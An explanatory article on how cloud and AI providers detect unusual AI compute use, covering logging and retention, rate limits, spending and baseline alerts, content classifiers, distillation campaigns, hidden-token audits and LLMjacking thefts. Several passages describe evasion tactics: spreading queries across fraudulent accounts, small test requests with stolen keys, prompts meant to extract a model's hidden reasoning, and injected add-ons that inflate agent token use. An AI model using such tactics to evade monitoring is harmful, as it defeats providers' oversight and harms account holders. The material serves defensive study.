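# Detection of unusual AI compute use by cloud providers, the cost of reasoning, and know-your-customer rules

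## What does a cloud provider see when a customer runs an AI model?

Cloud companies rent out computing power and keep records of how their customers use it. Detecting unusual AI compute use means searching those records for AI work that does not fit the customer. "Compute" means computing power, mainly time on the specialised chips (GPUs and similar accelerators) that run AI models. Such work may come from a thief using someone else's account or from a customer with a forbidden purpose. AI safety researchers also study cases where an AI system gains access to chips without permission. Governments are interested in the same records, and some have proposed or adopted know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require cloud companies to verify who their customers are.

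Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Most existing rules on AI compute concern training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the compute thresholds of the EU, the US and the UK attach no duty to inference. Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Many current models generate a long stretch of working, made up of reasoning tokens, before they answer, and more of this working tends to give better results on hard tasks. Getting better results from the same model this way is called inference scaling. It takes more chip time and money, so a covert user who uses it may also leave a larger trace, though its size depends on which traces the provider has.

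### Hosted models and rented compute

With a hosted model, the provider runs the model on its own machines, and the customer sends requests through a programming interface (API) and pays per token. With rented compute (infrastructure as a service), the customer rents chips or virtual machines by the hour and chooses what software to install, which may include a model downloaded for free.

Several kinds of company are called providers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models directly. The large clouds (Amazon Web Services or AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure) sell access to hosted models, both their own and other developers', and also rent out chips. Smaller GPU clouds mostly rent out chips. Resellers buy from any of these companies and sell to their own customers, so the original provider may know who the reseller is but not who its customers are. Google's *Advanced AI Safety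 Addendum* addresses this by contract, requiring anyone who resells the models it covers to bind customers to equivalent terms.

A model's brand does not reliably show which company runs it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists several ways to access Claude, the company's family of models. Anthropic processes the data of customers who come directly or through Microsoft's Foundry service. AWS processes the data of customers who use Amazon Bedrock, its service for hosted models. Google Cloud offers one version in which Anthropic processes the data and another in which Google does. Microsoft itself hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, and OpenAI has no access to the prompts or completions (a completion is everything a model generates in response to one request).

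### The records of one request

When a company's program sends a request to a model on Bedrock, it identifies itself with an access key, a credential that ties the request to a paying account. AWS records the request in CloudTrail, an activity log that runs by default in every AWS account. According to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, the entry includes the account number, the key identifier, the user name, the internet address the request came from, the software that sent it, the time, the region and the model.

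If the answer arrives piece by piece, a second entry records the token counts when the model has finished. AWS's sample shows a Claude request with 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens, logged in Oregon and answered in Virginia. Neither entry contains the prompt or the answer.

A reasoning model's output token count includes its reasoning as well as its answer, and the customer often cannot see the reasoning. On OpenAI's API, according to a reply in the forum thread *OpenAI Agent SDK*, output tokens are the billed total and reasoning tokens are the hidden part of it. A complaint on Google's developer forum, *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, describes a usage record that listed 15 prompt tokens and 18 answer tokens but a total of 175. The other 142 tokens were evidently reasoning, nearly eight times the length of the answer, and the interface did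 not list them separately. Google's cloud platform did report them separately for the same model.

Providers also count cached tokens. When many requests begin with the same long text, the provider can store the intermediate results of processing it and reuse them, and it usually charges less for those tokens. Usage records therefore differ between an account that sends the same manual a thousand times a day and one that sends a thousand different manuals.

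OpenAI's *Usage* describes an interface that totals an organisation's requests and its input, cached and output tokens for each time interval, and can break them down by key, project, user and model. It also reports costs. The totals have no separate field for reasoning tokens, so an administrator who watches only this interface can see that output has tripled but not whether the model is reasoning longer or writing longer answers. The records of individual requests do count reasoning tokens separately from the tokens in the answer.

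A Bedrock customer can also turn on a fuller log that stores whole prompts and answers with the caller's identity and the token counts, as described in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. AWS leaves this log off by default and delivers it to the customer's own account. It does not cover every interface through which customers reach Bedrock. A company that discovers a theft may therefore know how much the thief used but not what they used it for.

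### What the main vendors record

Bedrock is fairly typical. Ansari compared May 2026 documentation for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, AWS, and sorted what these providers record, or could record, into six monitoring mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What the record holds | State at the four vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Input and output tokens of each request | In production at all four |
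| Reasoning-token and cache accounting | Tokens spent on working, tokens reused from a cache | In production at all four |
| Account identity and request tracing | Which authenticated account sent the request | In production at all four, in varying depth |
| Location monitoring | Region that admitted and routed the request | In production, with gaps |
| Expert-activation logging | Which specialised parts of the model a request activated, as a clue to the type of work | Not offered to customers |
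| Energy monitoring | Energy used by each request | Not offered |

Ansari calls a record "in production" if a commercial product already generates it, and judges separately whether the record would satisfy a regulator or withstand a dishonest user. The identity check, for instance, shows that a request came with valid credentials for an account. It is not a full KYC check on the person or company behind the account, and a thief with a stolen key would pass it. The location record shows where a request entered and where the provider sent it, but doesn't prove which physical chip processed it.

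Energy gets the lowest rating, "speculative". Data centres have power meters and chips report their own power draw, as Ansari acknowledges, but no vendor in the survey turns these measurements into a figure for a single request, and nobody has worked out how a regulator would use such a figure. For a hosted model, the practical measure of effort is the token count.

### How long the text survives

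A provider needs token counts for its invoices. Prompts and answers are more sensitive, and providers usually delete them sooner. The terms changed several times in 2026, and those described below are the ones in force in November.

The most common retention limit is 30 days. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless its classifiers (automatic filters that look for harmful use) flag a conversation. It may then keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. According to its developer documentation, Anthropic retains no conversation content by default for most models, so 30 days is best read as a maximum.

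Cloud providers differ more in how much they keep. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only flagged traffic, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Claude Fable, the strongest Claude model on general sale, it stores all traffic. In both cases the limit is 30 days. Google may keep flagged prompts to its ordinary models for up to 90 days. For outside models that it classes as "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days. Ansari gives 60 days for this group, but the current addendum, last changed on July 30, supersedes that figure. Microsoft stores samples of flagged text from OpenAI's models for human reviewers, but its privacy documentation doesn't state for how long. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, put it at up to 30 days in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*.

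Anthropic itself requires the full logging of Claude Fable. Since June 2026 it has required at least 30 days' data retention for its most capable models on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. OpenAI agrees. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described to reporters a user who asks two questions that could each be innocent, one about a weakness in a company's software and, in a separate conversation, one about remote access (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

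The two companies chose different remedies. Many business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers after a request, and they objected to Anthropic's rule. In August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with keys the customer holds. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

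Anthropic announced a similar scheme in September, after talks with more than 100 enterprise customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company still defended the original rule, because some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen customer credentials and was hard to detect without monitoring traffic. The headline overstates the change, since Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days of retention as the default in November, with zero retention as a temporary option for eligible companies.

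Providers keep some records even under zero retention. OpenAI's version excludes customer content from the abuse logs, but OpenAI classes usage statistics and billing information separately, as system data. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. A provider without the text can therefore still detect that an account used forty times its normal number of tokens last night, which is enough to trigger some of the alarms for hosted models, but it cannot go back and read the text to learn what the tokens were for.

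### The records of a rented GPU

Suppose the same company rents a server with eight GPUs for a week and runs a downloaded model on it. The provider knows who opened the account, how they pay, which machine they rented and for how long. It bills them for 1,344 chip-hours (8 × 24 × 7). The provider can also measure the traffic between the machine and the internet, and it can collect telemetry, meaning automatic measurements such as the machine's power draw, memory use and temperature.

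The provider normally can't see prompts, answers or token counts, because the customer's own software handles them. The bill also contains much less information than a bill for a hosted model. It shows 1,344 chip-hours whether the server runs a model on hard problems day and night or sits idle, and only the telemetry would differ.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing information and basic data on hardware use are probably enough to distinguish broad types of work, such as training and inference, and to measure how much compute a customer has used. Experiments on chip telemetry can test how well this works in practice. A provider cannot see finer details, such as what data a customer used to train a model, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues focus on very large customers and exclude hosted models from their definition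 of a compute provider. A rule that used their definition would cover the eight rented GPUs, if the customer were large enough, but not the request to Bedrock.

### Who sees, who pays and who worries

The company that sees unusual use is often not the one that pays for it, and a third party may be worried about what the AI is doing. With Claude Fable on Bedrock, AWS holds the usage records and the text. The account holder pays, and learns of a theft from the invoice, or from CloudTrail if someone checks it. Anthropic insisted on the logging because it fears misuse of its model, but under AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the content and does not send it to Anthropic. A government with the same fear has access only through a law or a voluntary report.

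In Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic processes the Claude prompts while Microsoft handles identity and billing. On Google Cloud, Google's documentation requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to share retained data with Anthropic, but Anthropic describes that data as staying in Google's environment. AWS had a sharing requirement in June and has since replaced it, so Google's documentation may be out of date.

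The account holder and the provider also have different motives. An account holder wants to stop charges it does not owe, while the provider earns revenue from heavy use, at least until someone disputes the charge. A customer whose use grows tenfold in a week may also just have launched a successful product. Many customers are businesses, and thousands of their users can send requests through a single key. The provider's records then identify the business, and only the business can identify which user sent a request. OpenAI makes customers with zero retention responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, which leaves much of the monitoring to those customers.

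## How is unusual use of a hosted model picked out?

A provider that runs the model itself can look for unusual use in the account name, the token counts and sometimes the text of each request. The main methods are fixed limits on volume, spending alerts, comparison with an account's past use (its baseline), classifiers run on the text, and searches for links between accounts. Providers apply some of these to every customer and others only to customers who set them up or pay for them.

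### Quotas and rate limits

A rate limit caps how much an account can use in a short period. According to Ansari, OpenAI limits each organisation's requests and tokens per minute and per day, with separate limits for each model and for images and audio. Anthropic, Google and AWS have comparable limits.

Microsoft's example quota for GPT-4.1 on Azure is 5 million tokens and 5,000 requests per minute. A customer whose requests average more than 1,000 tokens reaches the token limit first, so long reasoning uses up the quota faster than short answers do. A customer at the token limit all day would use 7.2 billion tokens.

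Requests above the limit fail without anyone having to decide whether they are suspicious. The limit caps the damage from a theft or a programming error, but it is usually far above the customer's normal use. A company that normally uses 10 million tokens a day could increase its use 700-fold without reaching the quota in Microsoft's example.

Customers can also spread their use, because Microsoft sets this quota separately for each region and each subscription (a billing unit within an organisation's Azure account) and applies no limit to the organisation as a whole. One subscription can therefore use 5 million tokens a minute in each of several regions. In 2026 Microsoft began to pool quotas across all of a subscription's regions, starting with two speech models. Anthropic already applies a single limit to requests made under either of its two location settings.

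None of these limits applies across accounts that appear unrelated, and one threat Ansari names is a single user who splits queries among many accounts. Ansari assessed rate limiting against 12 combinations of adversary role and skill. It was relevant to six of them, adequate against two of those six and only partly effective against the other four.

### Spending alerts

A spending alert notifies the account holder when costs pass a chosen amount. OpenAI, for example, offers such alerts through its administrative interface. They work whether the cause is a thief, a faulty program or a colleague who switched to a more expensive model.

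A spending alert misses theft that keeps the total bill below its threshold. Suppose a company normally spends $8,000 a month and sets its alert at $10,000. A thief who adds $1,500 a month never triggers it. A thief who spends $5,000 a day triggers it within two days, but the charges continue until someone reads the message and disables the stolen key.

A hard cap on spending stops the model automatically when the credit runs out. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) recommends prepaid credit with a monthly limit for people who use OpenClaw, a popular program that lets an AI model operate a computer. This suits an individual better than a business whose customers depend on the model. Such a business may prefer risking an unexpected bill to cutting off its customers.

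### Comparison with past use

A baseline alert compares an account with its own history, so the same number of tokens can trigger an alert for one customer but not for another. Microsoft's "Suspected wallet attack - volume anomaly" alert flags volumes of requests and responses that do not fit an AI service's past use. A wallet attack is an attempt to run up someone's bill by sending their AI service heavy traffic. A related alert flags large numbers of identical requests. Microsoft classes both as medium severity.

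Besides volume, Microsoft's security-monitoring product, Sentinel, learns where each user normally connects from, which models they use and how each application normally behaves. It can compare sign-ins with AI requests to find "impossible travel", such as a user who appears in Berlin and then in Sydney ten minutes later. It also has templates for detecting unusual token consumption.

A provider needs a record of an account's past use to set a baseline. An account opened for abuse may be busy from its first day, which leaves no earlier period for comparison. Abuse that started before the provider began measuring looks normal. Gradual growth can raise the baseline, and a small excess can be hidden by ordinary daily variation, although a detector that adds up small excesses over several weeks may still find it.

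Many customers also don't have these alerts. Microsoft's AI alerts are part of Defender for AI Services, which Microsoft bills separately after a 30-day free trial. A small company with one API key and no security team is less likely than a bank to buy it.

### Content classifiers

Classifiers sort requests by content, so they can catch a single dangerous question from an account that uses very few tokens. Microsoft says that for OpenAI's models on Azure, classifiers first assign a type of harm and a severity to prompts and completions. Software then scores the customer's behaviour over time. Someone who repeatedly tries jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety rules) scores higher than someone with one flagged request.

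If the score suggests abuse, Microsoft may take a sample of the text for review. An AI model reviews the sample by default, and authorised employees review it when the model's confidence is too low. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

Microsoft lets customers with very sensitive data apply for an exemption from storage and human review, but acknowledges that this may make detection less accurate. AI models may still check the text as it passes through. If the models find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can slow or suspend the account, or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

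Amazon's process on Bedrock is broadly similar. If automated checks find a possible violation, AWS may email the address on the account to ask what the customer is doing, and may suspend a customer who does not reply. For Claude Fable, AWS staff may also review flagged text. Amazon uses no human reviewers for Nova Forge models, which customers build from its own Nova models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that label the type of harm and assign a confidence level. AWS then searches those labels for recurring behaviour without storing the text.

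Content classifiers detect harmful text, so they can miss misuse that involves only harmless text. A thief who uses a stolen key to translate novels or write ordinary software may never trigger one. The same is true of a company that sends millions of ordinary-looking questions to copy the model.

### Links between accounts: the copying campaigns

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic said these companies had broken its terms of service and its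 regional restrictions, since it does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence for who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
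| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Many ordinary business customers would exceed that in a day, so a volume limit on each account would have caught little. Content classifiers that look for dangerous requests would not have helped much either. One example prompt from Anthropic asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, a request any company might send. Anthropic recognised the pattern because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

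DeepSeek's accounts were the most clearly linked, as they shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was balancing the load between accounts, partly to avoid detection. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude an answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led there, which could serve as training data for a reasoning model. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and those grades could be used as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error.

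Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes. Its accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the average for the three campaigns combined. Later, Moonshot too tried to extract Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many legitimate customers also switch when a better model comes out, so accounts switching at the same time is weak evidence on its own. It adds to the evidence when the accounts already share other features.

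The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to models from American companies. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. These networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so one provider might see only part of a campaign. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, which helped Anthropic identify them.

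Anthropic has since built classifiers to detect patterns of copying and prompts meant to draw out the model's reasoning, and tools to detect coordination between accounts. It shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to open fraudulent accounts.

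The evidence for all this comes from Anthropic, which has not published the underlying metadata. Fortune (2026) reported the charges as allegations, and TechInformed noted that none of the three companies had responded publicly by the time it published. Anthropic also used the post to argue for export controls on AI chips, a policy it already supported. The claim that many accounts acted together is easier to accept than the attribution to particular companies, because a provider can measure shared payments and timing directly. Anthropic doesn't say in the post how many legitimate accounts its detectors flagged, or how long the campaigns ran before it noticed them.

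In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows users only in summary. One instruction told Gemini to think in the user's language. Google concluded from the range of questions that the aim was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

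Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. The report does not give the number of accounts involved. A distinctive instruction may have made these prompts easier to find than ordinary coding requests spread over thousands of accounts. Google attributes the copying attempts it has seen to private companies and researchers around the world. It had not seen government-backed hacking groups attack its models directly. Google can close accounts and also use defences that make Gemini's output less useful for training another model.

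### Why most alarms can be false

Abuse is rare compared with legitimate use, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 10 are abusive, and its detector flags 90% of abusive accounts and 1% of legitimate ones. It would flag 9 abusive accounts and about 1,000 legitimate ones, a precision of about 0.9%.

In general, if *s* is the share of accounts that are abusive, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

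precision = (*s* × *d*) / (*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*).

When *s* is very small, the false-alarm rate *f* matters much more than the detection rate *d*. In this example, perfect detection would catch one more abuser but leave precision at about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one legitimate account in 11,000. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing all 1,009 would take about 168 hours, and the provider would face that work every day if the detector ran daily.

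One remedy is to require two signals before flagging an account. If a second detector had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, about 8 abusive and 10 legitimate accounts would trigger both, and precision would rise to about 45%. In practice, the mistakes are often related. For example, a legitimate customer's successful product launch can bring more tokens, new locations and a new model in the same week.

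Another remedy is to search where abuse is more common. If all 10 abusive accounts were among 1,000 that joined through a start-up programme, the original detector would flag 9 of them and about 10 legitimate accounts, so its precision would be about 48%. This is a good reason for Anthropic to apply stricter checks to sign-up routes where abuse is more common.

Links between accounts can also help identify abuse. If 10 abusive accounts share a payment card, one confirmed case can lead an investigator to the other nine. The investigator still needs to check the link, because a university or an agency may also pay for many accounts with one card.

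The precision a provider needs depends on how it responds to an alarm. Mistakenly emailing a customer to check an unusual bill does little harm, but mistakenly suspending the account could shut down the customer's business. It is therefore sensible to review a case before acting, and to let the customer explain, as Microsoft usually does.

### Other causes of a spike

A sudden rise in token use often has an innocent cause. The customer may have launched a product, used the model to process a large archive, or switched to a model that reasons for longer. An agent, an AI model that works through a task in many steps with software tools, can also multiply its token use without anyone intending it.

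Each new step an agent takes may require the model to reread the earlier steps. An agent that gets stuck can repeat the same tool call indefinitely, and its input may grow each time. Zheng and colleagues describe a simple OpenClaw query that should have taken a few hundred tokens. The model repeatedly fetched a whole file for a comparison, using millions of tokens and costing up to several hundred dollars. That is thousands of times the expected amount, and a far larger rise than many thefts would cause. An alert for identical requests might catch such a loop, but would report it as a suspected attack.

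Attackers can also cause the spike without stealing an account. They may publish an add-on that makes an agent repeat its work, or hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads. In an experiment by Dong and colleagues, summarised by Zheng and colleagues, a malicious OpenClaw add-on sent the agent through repeated rounds of checking. Token use rose to six or seven times the normal level, and to about nine times in the most extreme case. The agent sometimes worked around the faulty steps on its own, which reduced the effect.

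Attacks on reasoning models can be harder for the victim to notice. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several that lengthen a model's reasoning, either by adding distractions to its input or by tampering with its training. Some leave the final answer unchanged but make the victim's bill much larger. If the reasoning is hidden, the usage record may be the only sign of the attack.

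In these cases the baseline alert correctly detects a change, but it cannot show whether the account holder, a thief, a faulty program or an outside attacker caused it. The number of requests, their source and the share of reasoning tokens can narrow down the cause. For instance, if the number of requests stays the same but each uses far more reasoning, the cause is more likely to be harder tasks or an attack on the model than a new product with many new users.

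### Can a customer check the hidden tokens?

It is also possible that the model did no extra work and the seller overcounted the tokens. Customers pay for hidden reasoning tokens but cannot count them directly.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, trained a small model called PALACE to estimate the number of hidden reasoning tokens from a question and its answer. They trained and tested it using DeepSeek models, whose reasoning is visible. In their main example, 63.81% of the estimates were within 33% of the true number. The rest were further off, so PALACE is better suited to checking many requests together than to disputing one.

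PALACE also relies on sample data from the provider it is checking. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it and two other audits against a simulated dishonest provider. By tampering with the sample data, the provider could raise PALACE's estimates by 247% on average, so an equally inflated bill could pass the audit.

In CoIn, another audit, the provider submits its hidden reasoning to a trusted auditor, who checks whether sampled parts make sense and relate to the answer. This check does not prove that the model produced all the reasoning while answering the question. The simulated provider padded the record with repeated reasoning and inflated the token count by 1,469% on average without being detected. At that rate, a customer who owed $100 for reasoning would have received a bill for about $1,569.

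The third audit covers reasoning the customer can read. The token count is still uncertain because software can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way. The auditor compares each reported count with a statistical estimate and accumulates the evidence over many requests. Hoque and colleagues found that small undercounts on most requests could offset large overcounts on a few in this evidence, and that the provider could overcharge by 50.85% over 1,000 requests.

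These experiments show weaknesses in the audits but are not evidence that any real provider cheats. All three audits depend on information the provider controls. Secure hardware could count the tokens and sign the count, but a dishonest provider could still feed it padded reasoning. A stronger check would tie the count to the computation that produced the answer. According to Ansari, none of the four main vendors offers such proof through its API. Ansari expects proof from secure hardware to be feasible within two to three years and purely cryptographic proof to take five to ten.

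A seller can also raise the bill while counting tokens honestly, by secretly making the model write more. Chen and colleagues tested five ways of doing this on four freely available models. Each method made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on average. The customer can see the extra tokens but doesn't know how long the answer would otherwise have been.

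Their audit gets around this by asking each question twice, the second time with an added instruction that encourages a longer answer. The second answer is much longer if the service is honest, but only slightly longer if the service has already stretched its answers, because it has less room to lengthen them further. With 20 questions, the audit raised an alarm 85.1% of the time on average, across services that manipulated anything from none to all of their answers. Its average false-alarm rate was below 2%.

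Chen and colleagues then tried the audit on 15 services that sell access to OpenAI's GPT models, and it flagged seven. At a 2% false-alarm rate, 15 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average. But the researchers had measured that rate on small open models, and the GPT models may respond differently to the added instruction. All seven services offered newer models such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, and the audit flagged none of the four that offered the older GPT-4o mini. But it also cleared some services that advertised the same newer models, so the model's name cannot explain the whole result. Chen and colleagues do not treat the flags as proof of manipulation, since they could not inspect how any of the services worked.

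## How is stolen AI capacity discovered?

LLMjacking means using someone else's paid access to a large language model (LLM), through stolen credentials or an exposed server. The security company Sysdig coined the word in 2024, modeling it on "cryptojacking", the secret use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In the published cases, the first to notice was usually a researcher watching for such thefts or a victim who had just received a bill.

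### The first report

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who stole cloud credentials from a web server with a known security hole. Their script could check whether stolen credentials worked on ten AI services, including Bedrock, Azure and OpenAI. Sysdig's researchers found the test requests in the activity log, where they had produced a characteristic error. The tests ran no real queries, so the error appeared before there were any significant costs. Sysdig published a rule that raises an alert when the error appears.

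The researchers also found signs of software that lets many people share a pool of accounts without seeing the credentials, which suggested that the intruders planned to sell access.

Brucato estimated that such a theft could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. The estimate uses Bedrock's initial quota for Claude 2, 500,000 tokens per minute in each region, and an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. That comes to $8 a minute or $11,520 a day per region, and $46,080 a day across four regions. This is an upper bound on volume at 2024 prices because it assumes the thief used the full quota in all four regions all day, and no victim in the report received a bill that large.

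The estimate also depends on the mix of input and output tokens. Output cost three times as much as input, so the same volume would have cost $23,040 a day if it were all input and $69,120 if all output. Quotas can now be much larger. Microsoft's example quota for GPT-4.1 allows ten times as many tokens per minute in a single region.

If a thief uses the whole quota, the owner's requests start to fail. A company that depends on the model may notice this before it sees the bill.

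Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported a tenfold rise in LLM requests during July 2024. According to CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate, driving costs to over $100,000*, Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock on July 11, or about one a second. Sysdig could only count the requests it saw, and one busy reseller could account for a rise of that size. Sysdig's February 2026 review, *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), describes an "industrialized" criminal market but gives no growth rate.

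Sysdig sells software that detects these attacks, and most of the other companies that publish figures on LLMjacking sell something similar. These companies' detailed accounts of individual cases are more useful than their statements about how fast the threat is growing.

### A resale market

A honeypot is a server that researchers expose on purpose to watch who attacks it. Between December 2025 and January 2026, a honeypot run by the AI security company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 sessions that the company classed as attacks. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) traced some of them to an organised resale business. Bots searched the internet for open model servers, and other machines tested these, typically two to eight hours later. A storefront then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the usual price.

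The 35,000 sessions came from several groups, so they do not measure the size of this business. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other tools. The time period is also uncertain, because one version of Cohen and Fogel's page gives it as 40 days, but their average of 972 sessions a day implies 36.

Not every session is a theft. According to *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of another honeypot, researchers cannot assume that traffic to an open server is malicious, because the server requires no password and legitimate research scanners visit such machines all the time.

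Pillar's researchers were watching the honeypot from the start, and no outside victim had to pay. A real owner might have noticed much later or never.

Resale also makes a theft harder to recognise from the pattern of use. A single thief may work at certain hours on certain tasks, but a stolen account that serves hundreds of subscribers receives varied requests around the clock. It can look to the provider like a business with many users behind one key.

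### Servers that produce no bill

On June 12, 2026, Sysdig's researchers watched someone use an open model server to run an automated hacking tool, which Clark (2026) describes in *LLMjacking evolved*. The tool identified the software on a target, matched it to known weaknesses and tried to break in, and the model made the decisions at each stage. It ran for about eight and a half hours that day and about six and a half hours two days later. Sysdig had access to the server's traffic, and each request contained the tool's full instructions for that stage, so the researchers could see how the tool worked.

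The evidence that this person meant to attack anyone is weak. Every target was on a private network, and the applications the tool tried to break into were practice programs. Clark accepts that the tool might have a legitimate use but points out that taking the computing power was still illegal.

The server ran Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own machine. It does not require a password by default. Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet, in more than 130 countries. Anyone who finds one can use its model, and no company sells the tokens, so there is no quota or invoice.

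The owner is still harmed, but the harm is harder to notice. A machine in the owner's office uses more electricity and responds more slowly to legitimate users. If the owner rents the machine by the hour, like the company with the eight GPUs, the bill may not change. However, *OllamaDrama* warns of severe financial losses when an open server passes requests on to a paid hosted model.

The hacking tool had requested seven models by name from the server, including three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama does not offer. Clark concludes that the developer had pointed the tool at a free server instead of a paid service. On the paid service, the provider's classifiers could have flagged the hacking instructions. The owner of an Ollama server could inspect its records, but an owner who left it open by mistake is probably not reading them. Clark expects such an owner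 to see a busier machine and an open connection, but no sign of what the stranger is doing.

### Why a stolen account looks legitimate

A stolen key passes the provider's identity check, and harmless requests do not set off the provider's content classifiers. The thief also sends requests to the same address as the owner and may use the same model.

The largest recent collection of cases, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), draws on incidents that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled in 2026. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) lists victims in financial services, retail, technology and transport. The intruders mostly got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials, some of which the owners had accidentally published in their own code.

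Intruders also try to avoid discovery by testing stolen keys with very small requests, avoiding accounts that store prompts, and repeatedly replacing the identities they use. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a case in which the victim's detection tools missed the tests altogether. Sysdig had caught its first intruders at this stage in 2024, so the tests can leave an early signal that goes unnoticed.

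The remaining signals concern the account's behaviour. MSSP Alert, a trade publication for companies that manage other firms' security, quoted advice that LLMjacking may be obvious only from abnormal logins or spikes in consumption. Recognising either one requires knowing the account's normal activity.

Some of Google's cases should have been easy to detect. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several incidents the victim had never switched on the AI service that the intruders used, so even one request was unusual. The intruders switched the service on with stolen credentials and ran up charges within minutes or hours. A company that does not use AI has little reason to set up alarms for it, and to the provider the activity may look like a customer trying a new product. Google now advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI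 service as a critical security incident.

In 2024, customers had to request access to the models on Bedrock before using them. AWS usually granted it quickly, and Brucato called the step a speed bump, but the activation leaves a record before the first charge.

### The bill as the first alarm

For a small company without usage alerts, the bill may be the only alarm.

In February 2026, a thief used a stolen key for Google's Gemini models to run up $82,314.44 in charges in 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. The victims were a team of three developers in Mexico. Their normal bill was $180 a month, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. On average, the thief spent $180 about every six minutes. The developers deleted the key, switched off Gemini and tightened their account security only after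 the charges had been run up.

A Brazilian family's tyre shop had even less time to react. Its owner described what happened on Google's developer forum, in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*. The shop's cloud bill had always been around $44 a month, but on June 10, 2026, Google charged $7,500 to the family's credit card within one hour, and another $6,500 was pending.

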